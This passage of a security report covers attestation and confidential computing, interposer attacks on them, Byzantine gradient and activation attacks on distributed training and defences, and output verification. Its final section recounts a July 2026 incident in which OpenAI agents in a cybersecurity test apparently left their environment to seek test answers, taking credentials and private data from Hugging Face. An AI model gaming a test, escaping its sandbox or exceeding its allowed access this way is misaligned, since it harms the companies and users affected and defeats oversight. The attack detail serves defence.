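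Hardware attestation fills part of the gap. The processor uses a built-in key to sign a description of the software that the machine started, and other parties check that description before sharing secrets with the machine. Providers normally combine this with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never gets.

### From boot to the release of a secret

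AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP, and Intel has a similar one called TDX. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain AMD's design in detail. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented machine and will send the key that decrypts the weights only if the machine is running the right software:

1. While the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's initial memory, a small security processor on the same chip measures each page. It computes new measurement = SHA-384(old measurement, hash of the page, address, type, permissions), where SHA-384 is a standard hash function.
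2. The virtual machine creates a key pair and requests a report. It can add 64 bytes of its own, which it uses for a hash of its public key and a random number from the company.
3. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from secrets in the chip and from the version of its firmware.
4. The company checks the signature and follows the certificates up to AMD's root key, of which it already has a copy. It also checks that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate.
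5. The company compares the measurement with the value it expects. It checks that debugging is off, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the 64 bytes are correct.
6. If everything matches, the company encrypts the secret with the virtual machine's public key. The hypervisor can deliver the message but can't read it.

Step 5 is essential because a valid signature proves only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip, which an attacker could also rent. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.

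Each measurement includes the previous one, so changing a single byte or loading the pages in a different order changes the final value. The company's build process therefore has to produce exactly the same bytes every time, because even a changed timestamp inside a program would make the check fail. Alternatively, the company can sign the expected measurement in advance, and other parties can check who signed it. This is easier when software changes often, but an intruder who steals the signing key can approve any software.

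The measurement typically covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the start-up settings, but nothing loaded later. On a training node, that leaves out the container image, the training program and the checkpoint. The measured software has to verify these files itself, for example by checking the disk against a hash in the start-up settings.

### GPUs and the links between them

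The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, where most of the computation takes place. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the feature works only with a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys and exchange encrypted data through a shared buffer outside their protected memory.

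The GPU derives its own attestation key from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. A program in the virtual machine requests the GPU's report, compares the measurements with reference values from NVIDIA, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. An outside party that relies on this program has to verify the virtual machine first, because the GPU check proves little if the virtual machine's own report is false.

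A large model needs several GPUs, and recent software can assign several to one confidential virtual machine. In this mode, NVIDIA encrypts traffic over PCIe, which connects the main processor to the GPUs, but not over NVLink, which connects the GPUs to each other, because encryption would slow NVLink down. Gu and colleagues expected NVLink encryption to arrive with Blackwell, the next generation. Without NVLink encryption, ranks on the same machine exchange activations unencrypted, and somebody who could tap the links or their switches might read or alter them. A dishonest technician poses more of a risk here than a remote intruder.

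Traffic between machines passes through a network card, which is outside the protected area. The fast transfers described earlier, in which the card takes data straight from GPU memory, therefore don't work with protected memory, and the sender has to put an encrypted copy in ordinary memory first. A newer approach, Trusted I/O, lets a virtual machine verify a device and then give it direct access. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux 6.19 added initial support for device authentication and PCIe encryption in February 2026, and Linux developers planned more for later versions.

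The overhead depends mainly on how much data crosses the boundary. Suppose a server loads 80 gigabytes of weights and one processor core encrypts four gigabytes per second, as in the earlier example. Encrypting the weights takes about 20 seconds at start-up, but later prompts and answers are so small that encrypting them takes almost no time. In the GIFT experiments described earlier, throughput fell by up to 10.7%, and confidential computing caused most of that loss.

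Training across machines is likely to slow down more. A model with eight billion parameters has 16 gigabytes of gradients at two bytes each. Encrypting them all for the network on one core would add four seconds to every step. Several cores could share the work, but they would still have to repeat it at each of thousands of steps.

### How nodes verify one another

The nodes that serve one request can check each other the same way the company checked its rented machine. Each node puts a hash of its public key in its report and uses that key for mutual TLS. Before sending any activations, it checks the other node's report and confirms that the key used for the connection matches the hash. PyTorch and NCCL don't do this, so the operator has to add it, for example with an encrypted private network between the virtual machines.

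Every node has to make the check. If one stage of a pipeline skips it, an intruder could put a false node next to that stage and receive users' activations, even if all the other nodes make the check.

Eight fully connected nodes form 28 pairs and need 56 checks, because each node in a pair checks the other. A thousand would need 999,000. A large cluster can instead have a central service check each node once and issue it a short-lived certificate that its peers accept. This cuts the number of checks to 1,000, but an intruder who takes over the service can use its signing key to admit any machine.

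### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple designed it so that nobody except the user can access the personal data in a request. It is a useful example because the user's own device decides which nodes to trust. Apple's description, which ComputerBase reproduces, implies a process like this:

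1. Apple records each release of the node software in a public log.
2. A node starts and produces an attestation that covers all of its code. Apple's code-signing rules prevent it from loading anything else.
3. The user's device compares the node's measurements with the releases in the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the key to the request so that only nodes that passed the check can recover it.

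The operator of an ordinary cloud service can change the software without telling anyone. In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a node running an unpublished version should not receive a request it can read. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers can download the published programs, check that the log is consistent, and run the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac.

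Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argues that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. If Apple or someone with its keys certified a false node, that node could present the measurements of a published release while running different software. The public log would not reveal this, because the release listed there would be genuine.

Trail of Bits was more positive about non-targetability, a design feature meant to stop an attacker from directing a chosen person's requests to a compromised node. If the system spreads requests evenly over 1,000 nodes, an intruder on one node gets about 0.1% of them and can't choose whose they are.

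Apple has since extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's cloud. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of all the Google hardware in the fleet, in which new entries can't replace old ones. For parts that an intruder could use to steal user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor's hardware should not be enough to create a false node.

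Developers use Phala Network's dstack to run containers, including interfaces to language models, in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that networks of this kind often let any machine join from anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation. Unlike Apple, which knows which machines belong to its fleet, a network with open membership relies almost entirely on the attestation keys.

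### What researchers could inspect in NVIDIA's design

A customer who relies on GPU attestation also has to trust firmware and drivers that NVIDIA has mostly not published. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University tried to find out how the system works by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record messages to and from the GPU, intercepting calls to an encryption library, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their machine had eight H100s, but they could test only one at a time because it didn't support confidential computing across several GPUs.

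The researchers first tested the barrier that keeps the host out of the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings. They read all 4.2 million positions in the register space. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the exposed ones were dangerous.

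They then examined six routes for data between the virtual machine and the GPU. On one route, the driver encrypted the content of its commands but not the information about their order. An intruder who controlled the host could see when the driver sent commands, and might be able to repeat, reorder or omit some of them. On another route, the time a large transfer took hinted at its size. When the GPU finished erasing old data, it sent an unprotected completion signal, which an intruder could alter.

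None of these weaknesses exposed a prompt or a model's weights. But CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, handles the transfer of weights and user data, and the relevant parts of it are closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see that CUDA obtained encryption keys, but could only infer how it used them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining control information.

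### Three attacks on the memory connection

In 2025, researchers demonstrated three attacks in which a person with physical access to a server could cheaply defeat the processor's side of the protection. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Server processors encrypt data before it reaches the memory, but to protect large amounts of memory quickly they use deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without the key.

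| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | A machine's attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel's provisioning key for the machine, and forged AMD reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Intel's provisioning key for the machine, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

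SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of a program rather than a whole virtual machine. The provisioning key certifies a machine's attestation keys, so anyone who has it can create new keys that look genuine.

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built the WireTap equipment from second-hand electronics. They extracted the key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

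Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, could redirect the processor's memory accesses as well as observe them. De Meulemeester (2026), one of its developers, says the attack worked on AMD systems with the latest firmware defences and let the researchers put lasting backdoors in protected virtual machines.

TEE.fail extended the WireTap attack to newer memory. Earlier researchers had estimated that the equipment for this would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key from an Intel machine that Intel's service still rated as fully trusted and up to date. They then ran a dstack-based language-model interface with no hardware protection and used the stolen key to pass the checks. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They didn't need NVIDIA's GPU key for this, because they could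 already forge the Intel report.

The vendors consider these attacks outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM, and pointed to a 2021 publication that already stated the limits of its memory encryption. It recommended a stronger mode on newer processors to protect against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel did not change its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about a related method.

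This position is reasonable for a company that runs its own guarded data centre, because a remote intruder with root on a node can't install a circuit board. But KU Leuven points out that maintenance staff or a government could get brief access to a server. Many customers use confidential computing because they don't want to trust the people who run the building, and the attacks remove much of the protection those customers were promised.

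In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root secret behind the attestation key on AMD's Milan processors, the first to support SEV-SNP. AMD had protected this secret against reading but not properly against modification. The attack required full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, which an intruder might get through the management controllers described earlier. The root secret yields valid keys for every firmware version, so a stolen secret still works after an update. Asad and colleagues say that AMD has patched the flaw that gave the researchers their initial access.

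### How far a stolen attestation key reaches

Anyone who extracts the attestation key from one chip can sign a report about any machine, even one that doesn't exist. An attacker could buy a used server, extract its key at home, and produce a report with the measurement that a cluster expects. If the cluster accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, the false node can join and receive whatever its peers send to verified members. In the access graph, an attack could then start from any accepted chip, including one whose owner has no connection with the cluster.

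Secret, a blockchain system that runs programs on confidential data, gives all its validating nodes the same master key and relies on SGX to protect it. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. Attestation controlled which nodes received the master key, but it could not limit the damage once one node leaked it.

If a chip's key is stolen, AMD can add its certificate to a published revocation list, and verifiers that check the list will reject reports from that chip. But someone has to discover the theft first, and KU Leuven's researchers say their attack leaves no trace. Revocation is therefore more useful after a public incident than against a thief who avoids detection.

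An operator can also accept only chips on a list. As a rough example, suppose each chip has an independent one-in-a-million chance that somebody has extracted its key. A cluster that accepts any of a million chips has a 63% chance of accepting at least one stolen key, compared with about 0.006% for a cluster that accepts only its own 64 chips. AMD's normal reports contain a chip identifier that makes such a list possible. Some cloud providers use an alternative key whose certificate omits the identifier, so their customers have to rely on the provider's records.

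Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to restrict machines by location or chip. Intel suggests that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the machines' certificates. A key stolen from an approved chip still works elsewhere, so an operator should also check that the connection comes from that machine's place on the network. Giving each node its own secrets, rather than one master key, limits the loss if the chip and network checks both fail.

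### Genuine software with a flaw

A node can pass attestation and still be easy to take over. Suppose it runs an old version of vLLM with the unsafe pickle messages described earlier. Its measurement matches the expected value because the flaw was already in the software when the operator approved it. An intruder who exploits the flaw can run code inside the protected virtual machine. Memory encryption protects against the hypervisor but not against this intruder, who can use the node's private key and any secrets its owner has already released to it.

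A fresh report wouldn't reveal an intrusion that happened after startup, because the measurement only describes how the machine started. The intruder may also be able to request a report that contains their own key. Asad and colleagues also warn that attestation doesn't rule out side channels, such as those between GPU partitions.

The operator can fix the flaw, remove the old measurement from the accepted list and restart the nodes. Nodes with the old version then can't rejoin, and the restart removes any change the intruder made only in memory. Until then, attestation does little to stop an intruder who enters through the model server. If all eight nodes in a deployment run the same flawed version and accept one another's messages, that intruder can probably reach all eight.

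## What a compromised member can do to the joint computation

An intruder who takes over a running node also takes over its role in the job. The node's certificate remains valid, its attestation covers only how the machine started, and the other nodes can't continue without its results. Researchers use the term "Byzantine node" for a member that may send arbitrary values, including malicious ones. The intruder can read any data the node processes and falsify anything it sends to the other nodes, without breaking into anything else.

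### What a member can read

The table shows what an intruder with root on one node of eight GPUs can read under each way of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Weights within reach | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | The whole model | The node's training examples and the averaged gradients |
| Fully sharded data parallelism | A stored slice, and the rest of the model as it arrives during each pass | The node's training examples and its slice of the averaged gradients |
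| Tensor parallelism inside the node | Every layer that the node's GPUs share | The activations of those layers |
| Pipeline parallelism across nodes | The layers of one stage | The activations entering and leaving that stage |
| Expert parallelism across nodes | Some of the experts, and usually the layers that every token uses | The activations of tokens sent to those experts |

In some models, each token passes through only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts. Expert parallelism spreads these experts across GPUs. DeepSeek-V3's developers divided its experts 64 ways, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) in *Agora*. With eight GPUs per node, an intruder on one node would find about an eighth of the experts.

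The first stage of a pipeline receives the input text, and the last stage produces the model's predictions. A middle stage receives only lists of numbers, but an intruder with a copy of the earlier layers could test guesses about the text that produced them.

Suppose the 64 nodes of the earlier cluster hold eight copies of the four-terabyte model, each split into eight stages. Each node then holds half a terabyte of weights, and an intruder needs one node from every stage to assemble the model. Eight nodes chosen at random would cover all the stages only about 0.4% of the time. This protection disappears if a compromised node can read the shared checkpoint directory, which contains the whole model.

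Some developers use pipeline stages to keep the weights from the people who help train them. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, trains models on contributors' computers connected over the internet. In a 40-day run, 330 contributor nodes helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven pipeline stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself.

Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever has the full weights, which seems right for a contributor with one machine. However, Pluralis's own nodes saved checkpoints of the stages. Its admission service also sent new workers to whichever stage had too few, so someone with several machines might have collected several of the middle stages.

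### How one gradient can control the average

Under data parallelism, the group applies the average of its workers' gradients. The average is a linear rule, meaning that it multiplies each gradient by a fixed, non-zero weight (here 1/*n*) and adds the results. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no linear rule tolerates even one Byzantine worker.

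The proof is short. Suppose *n* workers send gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₙ, and an intruder controls the last worker and wants the average to equal *u*. The intruder needs

(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n* = *u*,

so the last worker sends

*g*ₙ = *n*·*u* − (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ₋₁).

For example, suppose seven of eight workers send +1 for a single parameter, and an intruder who controls the eighth wants the average to be −1. The eighth worker sends 8 × (−1) − 7 = −15, which makes the average (7 − 15) / 8 = −1. Every copy of the model then moves this parameter in the wrong direction. The intruder can do the same for all the other parameters at once. If the workers have unequal weights, the intruder subtracts the weighted sum of the other workers' values from the target and divides the result by the compromised worker's weight. The median of the eight values in this example, however, is still +1.

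Blanchard and colleagues assume that the intruder knows what the other workers will send. A rough guess is usually good enough, and the compromised worker can make one by computing an honest gradient itself. If the seven honest values actually sum to 6, the same −15 produces an average of about −1.1.

Training programs often clip the averaged gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a set length. This limits how far the model moves in one step, but the intruder still controls the direction.

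### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which uses one worker's gradient instead of the average:

1. The operator chooses *f*, the largest number of Byzantine workers that the rule should tolerate.
2. For each gradient, Krum calculates the squared distance to every other gradient.
3. It adds up the *n* − *f* − 2 smallest of these distances to get the gradient's score.
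4. It applies the gradient with the lowest score.

The guarantee requires *n* ≥ 2*f* + 3, so with eight workers it holds for up to two Byzantine ones. In the example with *f* = 1, Krum scores each gradient by adding its five smallest squared distances to the other gradients. Each honest gradient scores 0, and the false one scores 5 × 16² = 1,280.

Krum ignores the largest distances because two intruders could otherwise work together to get one of their gradients chosen. Suppose six honest workers send +1, one intruder sends −1, and the other sends −13 only to move the average of all eight to −1. A rule that picked the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would choose the −1, because it lies exactly at the average. Krum with *f* = 2 counts only the distances to each gradient's four nearest neighbours, so it chooses +1.

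*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes two simpler rules, which treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the workers sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. In the original example, removing one value at each end drops the −15 and one +1, so the average is +1.

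According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), the error of the trimmed mean is of order α/√*k* + 1/√(*km*), ignoring logarithmic factors, where α is the share of Byzantine workers, *m* is the number of workers and *k* is the number of examples each worker has. Adding workers shrinks only the second term, so an intruder who controls a constant share of the workers keeps some influence however large the group becomes.

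### Where these rules fail

An intruder can send a small, consistent bias instead of extreme values. For example, if a parameter should stay where it is, seven honest workers might send gradients of −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which average zero. The intruder also sends −0.6, which looks like an honest value. The median of the eight is then −0.1, and so is the trimmed mean with one value removed from each end. Over 1,000 steps, this bias adds up to −100, while random errors in the honest gradients mostly cancel out. In practice, the honest gradients would counter the bias as the parameter moved, so it would settle in the wrong place instead of drifting forever.

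Baruch and colleagues described an attack of this kind in 2019, and Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, adapted it for pipelines.

Robust rules can also discard honest work. Blanchard and colleagues assume all honest workers draw their examples from the same source. Suppose five workers have English text and three have Korean text, and one parameter matters only for Korean. The five send 0 for it and the three send 8. The average is 3, but the median is 0, so the Korean examples never change that parameter. *PIRATE* (2019) reports that most existing methods perform poorly when workers' data differ in this way. In a single cluster, the operator can shuffle the data first, so this is a minor problem. It is much more serious when contributors train on their own data.

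Even with shuffled data, honest gradients contain random error, because each worker sees only some of the examples. Krum's guarantee for eight workers, one of them an intruder, applies only if that error is typically below about 23% of the true gradient's length. With two intruders, the limit is about 16%. Workers can reduce the error by using more examples per step, but they need four times as many to halve it. The condition becomes harder to meet as the true gradient shrinks during training.

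Large models weaken the guarantees for the median and trimmed mean as well. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) shows that, without strong assumptions about the honest gradients, their worst-case error exceeds the best achievable by a factor equal to the square root of the number of parameters. For eight billion parameters, that factor is about 89,000. Actual errors may be far smaller, but the theory gives an operator little assurance that they will be. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) still calls this dependence on the number of parameters a known limitation.

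### Why training clusters seldom use them

One obstacle to using Krum is the amount of communication it requires. Avraham and colleagues note that in an ordinary ring average, each worker sends roughly twice the size of the gradient. The workers pass partial sums around, so none needs to see another's complete gradient. Krum, however, has to compare the individual gradients. With 64 copies of a model that has 16 gigabytes of gradients, collecting every gradient at every worker would require each worker to receive about 1,008 gigabytes per step instead of 32.

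Workers can calculate a coordinate-wise median with much less traffic if they divide the parameters among themselves. Each of the 64 would collect every worker's values for one sixty-fourth of the parameters, compute the medians and send them back. But an intruder who controls one of these workers could return any values for that worker's share. In Agora, only Pluralis's own nodes combine the contributions, although Avraham and colleagues give reliability as the reason.

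Krum also compares 2,016 pairs of complete gradients for 64 workers, then discards 63 of the workers' gradients. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring gradients, so less of the workers' computation is wasted.

More basically, robust rules need enough honest workers. In the earlier eight-node job, an intruder on one node can probably reach the other seven, which leaves no honest gradients for the rule to use. Operators of a single cluster therefore have good reason to focus on preventing lateral movement. They already have ways to recover from crashes. Meta's training of Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and centralized systems typically recover from these by restarting from a checkpoint. Crash recovery doesn't detect a node that keeps running and sends false values.

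### False activations

Robust averaging doesn't help at the boundary between two pipeline stages, because the next stage receives only one set of activations for each batch and no other worker has calculated the same ones. Tensor parallelism has a similar weakness, because each GPU contributes a different part of every result. In a pipeline, a false activation can also distort everything that later stages calculate, so an honest worker may appear to be the source of the error.

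Dolatabadi and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, measured the damage with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They split it into 16 stages with eight workers each and made two workers in every stage malicious, with only a quarter of the malicious workers active at a time. Without an attack, the model finished with a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 3.82. When the malicious workers sent zeros instead of activations, the loss was 11.76, roughly the loss from guessing at random from Llama 3's vocabulary.

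The SENTINEL defence puts a trusted verifier between the stages. The verifier keeps a moving average of normal activations and gradients and compares each new message with that average in four ways. It bans a worker after five suspicious messages, or immediately if one is extremely far from normal. It also signals later verifiers to disregard anomalies that started upstream, so they don't penalise honest workers.

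SENTINEL took about six or seven steps to catch the workers that sent zeros, and the loss then returned to normal. It also caught every worker that disguised false activations as ordinary noise. But it caught none of the workers that reversed the gradients they sent backwards through the pipeline, presumably because a reversed gradient has the same size and spread as a genuine one. It also missed those that randomly changed the signs of some gradient values.

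Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks that escape detection do little harm. The undetected sign changes raised the loss to as much as 3.99, so the model gave the correct next token about 16% less probability on average. Training did not fail, but a developer would probably want to avoid that loss of quality. The experiments tested attempts to disrupt training, and an unchanged loss would not rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare phrase.

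The method requires little computation, but it needs honest workers for the first 1,000 steps, an honest majority in every stage and a trusted verifier on every route. Recalculating each stage's work would avoid relying on statistics but take about half of the available computing power. Checking only a random sample would use less computing power, but it might catch some attacks too late, since they can damage the model within a few steps.

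### Training on machines with different owners

When training runs on machines with different owners, the operator can't assume that the network is trustworthy or that the administrators are honest, so developers try to check the work itself.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gave untrusted machines the part of the work that was easiest to check. The project trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to problems and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. Contributors' machines wrote the answers, while trusted machines checked them and updated the weights. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much computation as the machines that updated the weights. Each contributor downloaded the full model, 62 gigabytes of weights, so this design does not keep the weights secret.

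The main check uses a method called TOPLOC, from Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*:

1. While it writes an answer, the contributor's machine records the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden state (its last internal result before it chooses a token) once every 32 tokens.
2. It compresses each set of values into a 258-byte proof and submits the proofs with the answer.
3. A trusted validator runs the same model over the complete prompt and answer, and compares its own values with the proof.
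4. It allows small differences, because GPUs round numbers differently, and rejects the answer if the differences are too large.

Writing an answer takes one pass through the model per token, but the validator can process all the tokens in a single pass. INTELLECT-2's validators usually finished within a minute, and making the proofs slowed the contributors by about 1%. A cryptographic alternative, zkLLM, needs 986 seconds to prove one token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days.

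TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision that Ong and colleagues tried, with no false alarms. They expect small changes to the weights or prompt to be harder to detect. The method also doesn't show whether the large model generated the answer. A contributor could generate it with a smaller model, then run the large model over it once to make a valid proof. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also check whether the tokens' probabilities are typical of the large model's own output.

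INTELLECT-2 assigns the problems, so contributors can't choose easy ones. The reward for each answer is less well protected, because contributors' machines ran the tests for programming problems and the validators' listed checks confirm only that a reported reward is within the permitted range. A false report that a wrong answer was correct might therefore pass. Validators check a random sample of submissions and remove contributors who fail. The threat of removal is a good deterrent for someone who wants to keep earning rewards, but a weaker one for an intruder using another person's machine.

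Some projects also let untrusted contributors train a model from scratch, which is harder to check because the contributors produce the updates themselves. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each contributor trains a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model for 30 steps before sending an update. A validator applies some of the updates separately and measures whether each improves the model's predictions on a small batch of data. It also checks whether the update helps more with the data assigned to that contributor than with other data, which exposes contributors who copy someone else's work.

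The system then scales the selected updates relative to their median size and averages them. In the example with eight workers, scaling would turn the −15 into −1, and the average would be (7 − 1) / 8 = 0.75. The intruder could weaken the average but no longer reverse it. An update that improves ordinary predictions while adding a hidden behaviour might still pass, since a small test batch probably wouldn't trigger that behaviour.

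Lidin and colleagues also compress the updates more than 146 times. With 30 steps between updates, each contributor uploads less than a four-thousandth of the data it would upload by sending a full gradient at every step. Contributors can then download the selected updates individually, which removes much of the communication problem that makes robust rules impractical in an ordinary cluster.

Agora relies more on admission. Its admission service verifies a contributor's software package before letting the machine join, but unless hardware attestation supports this check, someone who controls the machine may be able to run different software afterwards. The workers in each stage average their weights in proportion to the number of examples each has processed. Because this rule is linear, Blanchard and colleagues' result applies to any worker that gets past admission, and a dishonest worker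 could gain even more influence by overstating its number of examples.

### A corrupted stage in a model server

A compromised stage in a model server changes the model's answers rather than its weights. In the earlier example with two nodes, the second node calculates the last layers, so an intruder there can choose the output text. An intruder on the first node can replace a user's activations with those for another prompt, and the second node then correctly computes an answer to the wrong prompt. False entries in the KV cache can affect the rest of a conversation.

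A compromise is more serious if the model is an agent, because its output includes instructions to tools. An intruder on either node could send commands with the agent's permissions, even if the node has no credentials for those tools. In the access graph, this adds an edge from every stage to everything the agent is allowed to do.

An operator can check answers by recomputing them on separate nodes, much as INTELLECT-2's validators do. Comparing hidden states would reveal false activations from the first node, but it could miss an intruder on the second node who chose different tokens, because recomputing from the altered text would give the same hidden states. The checker therefore also has to compare each token with the model's own probabilities. Any clear departure is suspicious if the server always picks the most likely token, but if it picks at random among likely tokens, an intruder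 has some freedom to steer the answer without detection.

To find the compromised stage, the operator needs a record of the activations at each boundary. A checker with a copy of one stage's layers can then recompute that stage from its recorded input. These records take up storage and contain users' data in another form, so the operator might keep them only briefly.

Checking a random 5% of answers takes little compute, but it mainly finds widespread corruption. An intruder who alters 20 answers has about a 36% chance of escaping detection, and one who alters a single answer has a 95% chance. For an agent, the operator can recompute every output that would trigger an important action and delay the action until the result is in. Ong and colleagues measured a validation time of 81 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, a delay that few users would notice. The checker should receive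 the prompt directly from the front process and run on nodes that the model server can't control. Otherwise, the same intruder could falsify both the answer and the check.

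## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models running as agents in an internal cybersecurity test left their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. They were apparently looking for answers to the test. The intrusion involved several of the weaknesses described so far.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible, and published a fuller timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces passages in which the company counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which led nowhere. In those passages, the company also says that a capable human could have found the same flaws, which included overly broad access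 and long-lived credentials. OpenAI has also published a technical report on the incident.

The agents discovered new software flaws, but once inside Hugging Face they made much of their progress with valid credentials. In *Every credential was a read*, Delinea counts twelve steps in the escalation. In ten, the agents read something, and in the other two they made tokens from what they had already read. Delinea sells identity-security products and so has an interest in this interpretation, but OpenAI's account of the same steps broadly supports it.

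### From one dataset worker to several clusters

Hugging Face runs programs called dataset workers, which process the datasets that users upload. The steps below come from OpenAI's report and, for some of the permissions, from trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, which summarises Hugging Face's timeline:

1. The workers processed uploaded datasets unsafely. This gave the agents the credentials stored with one worker and later let them run code, eventually on 41 workers. The next boundary was between a worker and its node.
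2. The workers could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gave them the node's identity. The next boundary was between that node and the rest of the cluster.
3. A storage driver had a service account that could create pods anywhere in the cluster. With this account, the agents got root on at least one node. The next boundary was between clusters.
4. A worker's service account could read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. More than one cluster accepted this credential, and it came with administrator rights.

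The tool listed about 54 clusters or other destinations, but the agents did not take over all of them. OpenAI confirms that they had administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and a pod in another with full access to its node.

The agents ran their first command on a worker at 16:07 UTC on 11 July. According to OpenAI, they had administrative and host-level access on several clusters less than 13 hours later. The storage driver's tokens were valid for 24 hours, longer than the agents took to gain this access. Shorter token lifetimes alone would probably not have slowed the agents much, because they used new credentials almost immediately.

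The agents used long-lived keys to get further. Tailscale (2026), which makes the virtual private network (VPN) that Hugging Face used, reports that the agents read a single store of 136 keys. One of these let new machines join Hugging Face's internal network as automated test machines, and anyone who had it could use it repeatedly from anywhere. Over several days, the agents used it to add 181 machines from outside. OpenAI explains that the VPN also let the agents bypass the network restrictions on Hugging Face's code repositories, so in this case one stolen key defeated the network segmentation.

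The agents also obtained a signing key. They used it to forge a token that Hugging Face's storage service accepted, and downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. They used another stolen credential to reach the company's source code, and downloaded four private repositories in all.

### Boundaries that held

In one run, an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a node's temporary credential from a compromised worker. OpenAI reports that the credential let the agent read only that node and its pod. The cluster denied the agent's requests for wider lists of its contents and for its secrets. Kubernetes' limits on node accounts should produce this result, although OpenAI doesn't name the control responsible.

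Other agents got past the same boundary by using the storage driver's powerful account. Palo Alto Networks had warned of this kind of risk in 2022.

The agents also used an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. The application required no authentication, and the agents got root inside its container. Modal says that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so the intrusion evidently did not spread to other customers. But the container could connect to the internet, and the agents used it as a base for attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to break out of the container, so Modal's isolation may have been tested less severely than the cluster that refused the agent's requests.

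Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents read one of the dataset service's internal databases but never wrote to it, and network records rule out bulk copying.

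The agents had permission to change source code. They opened a draft pull request (a proposed change to a repository) and triggered an automated test, but nobody merged the change or released software containing it. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) attributes this to policies on what the automated system could run. Without those policies, the agents might have reached every machine that installed Hugging Face's software.

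### The shared package credential at OpenAI

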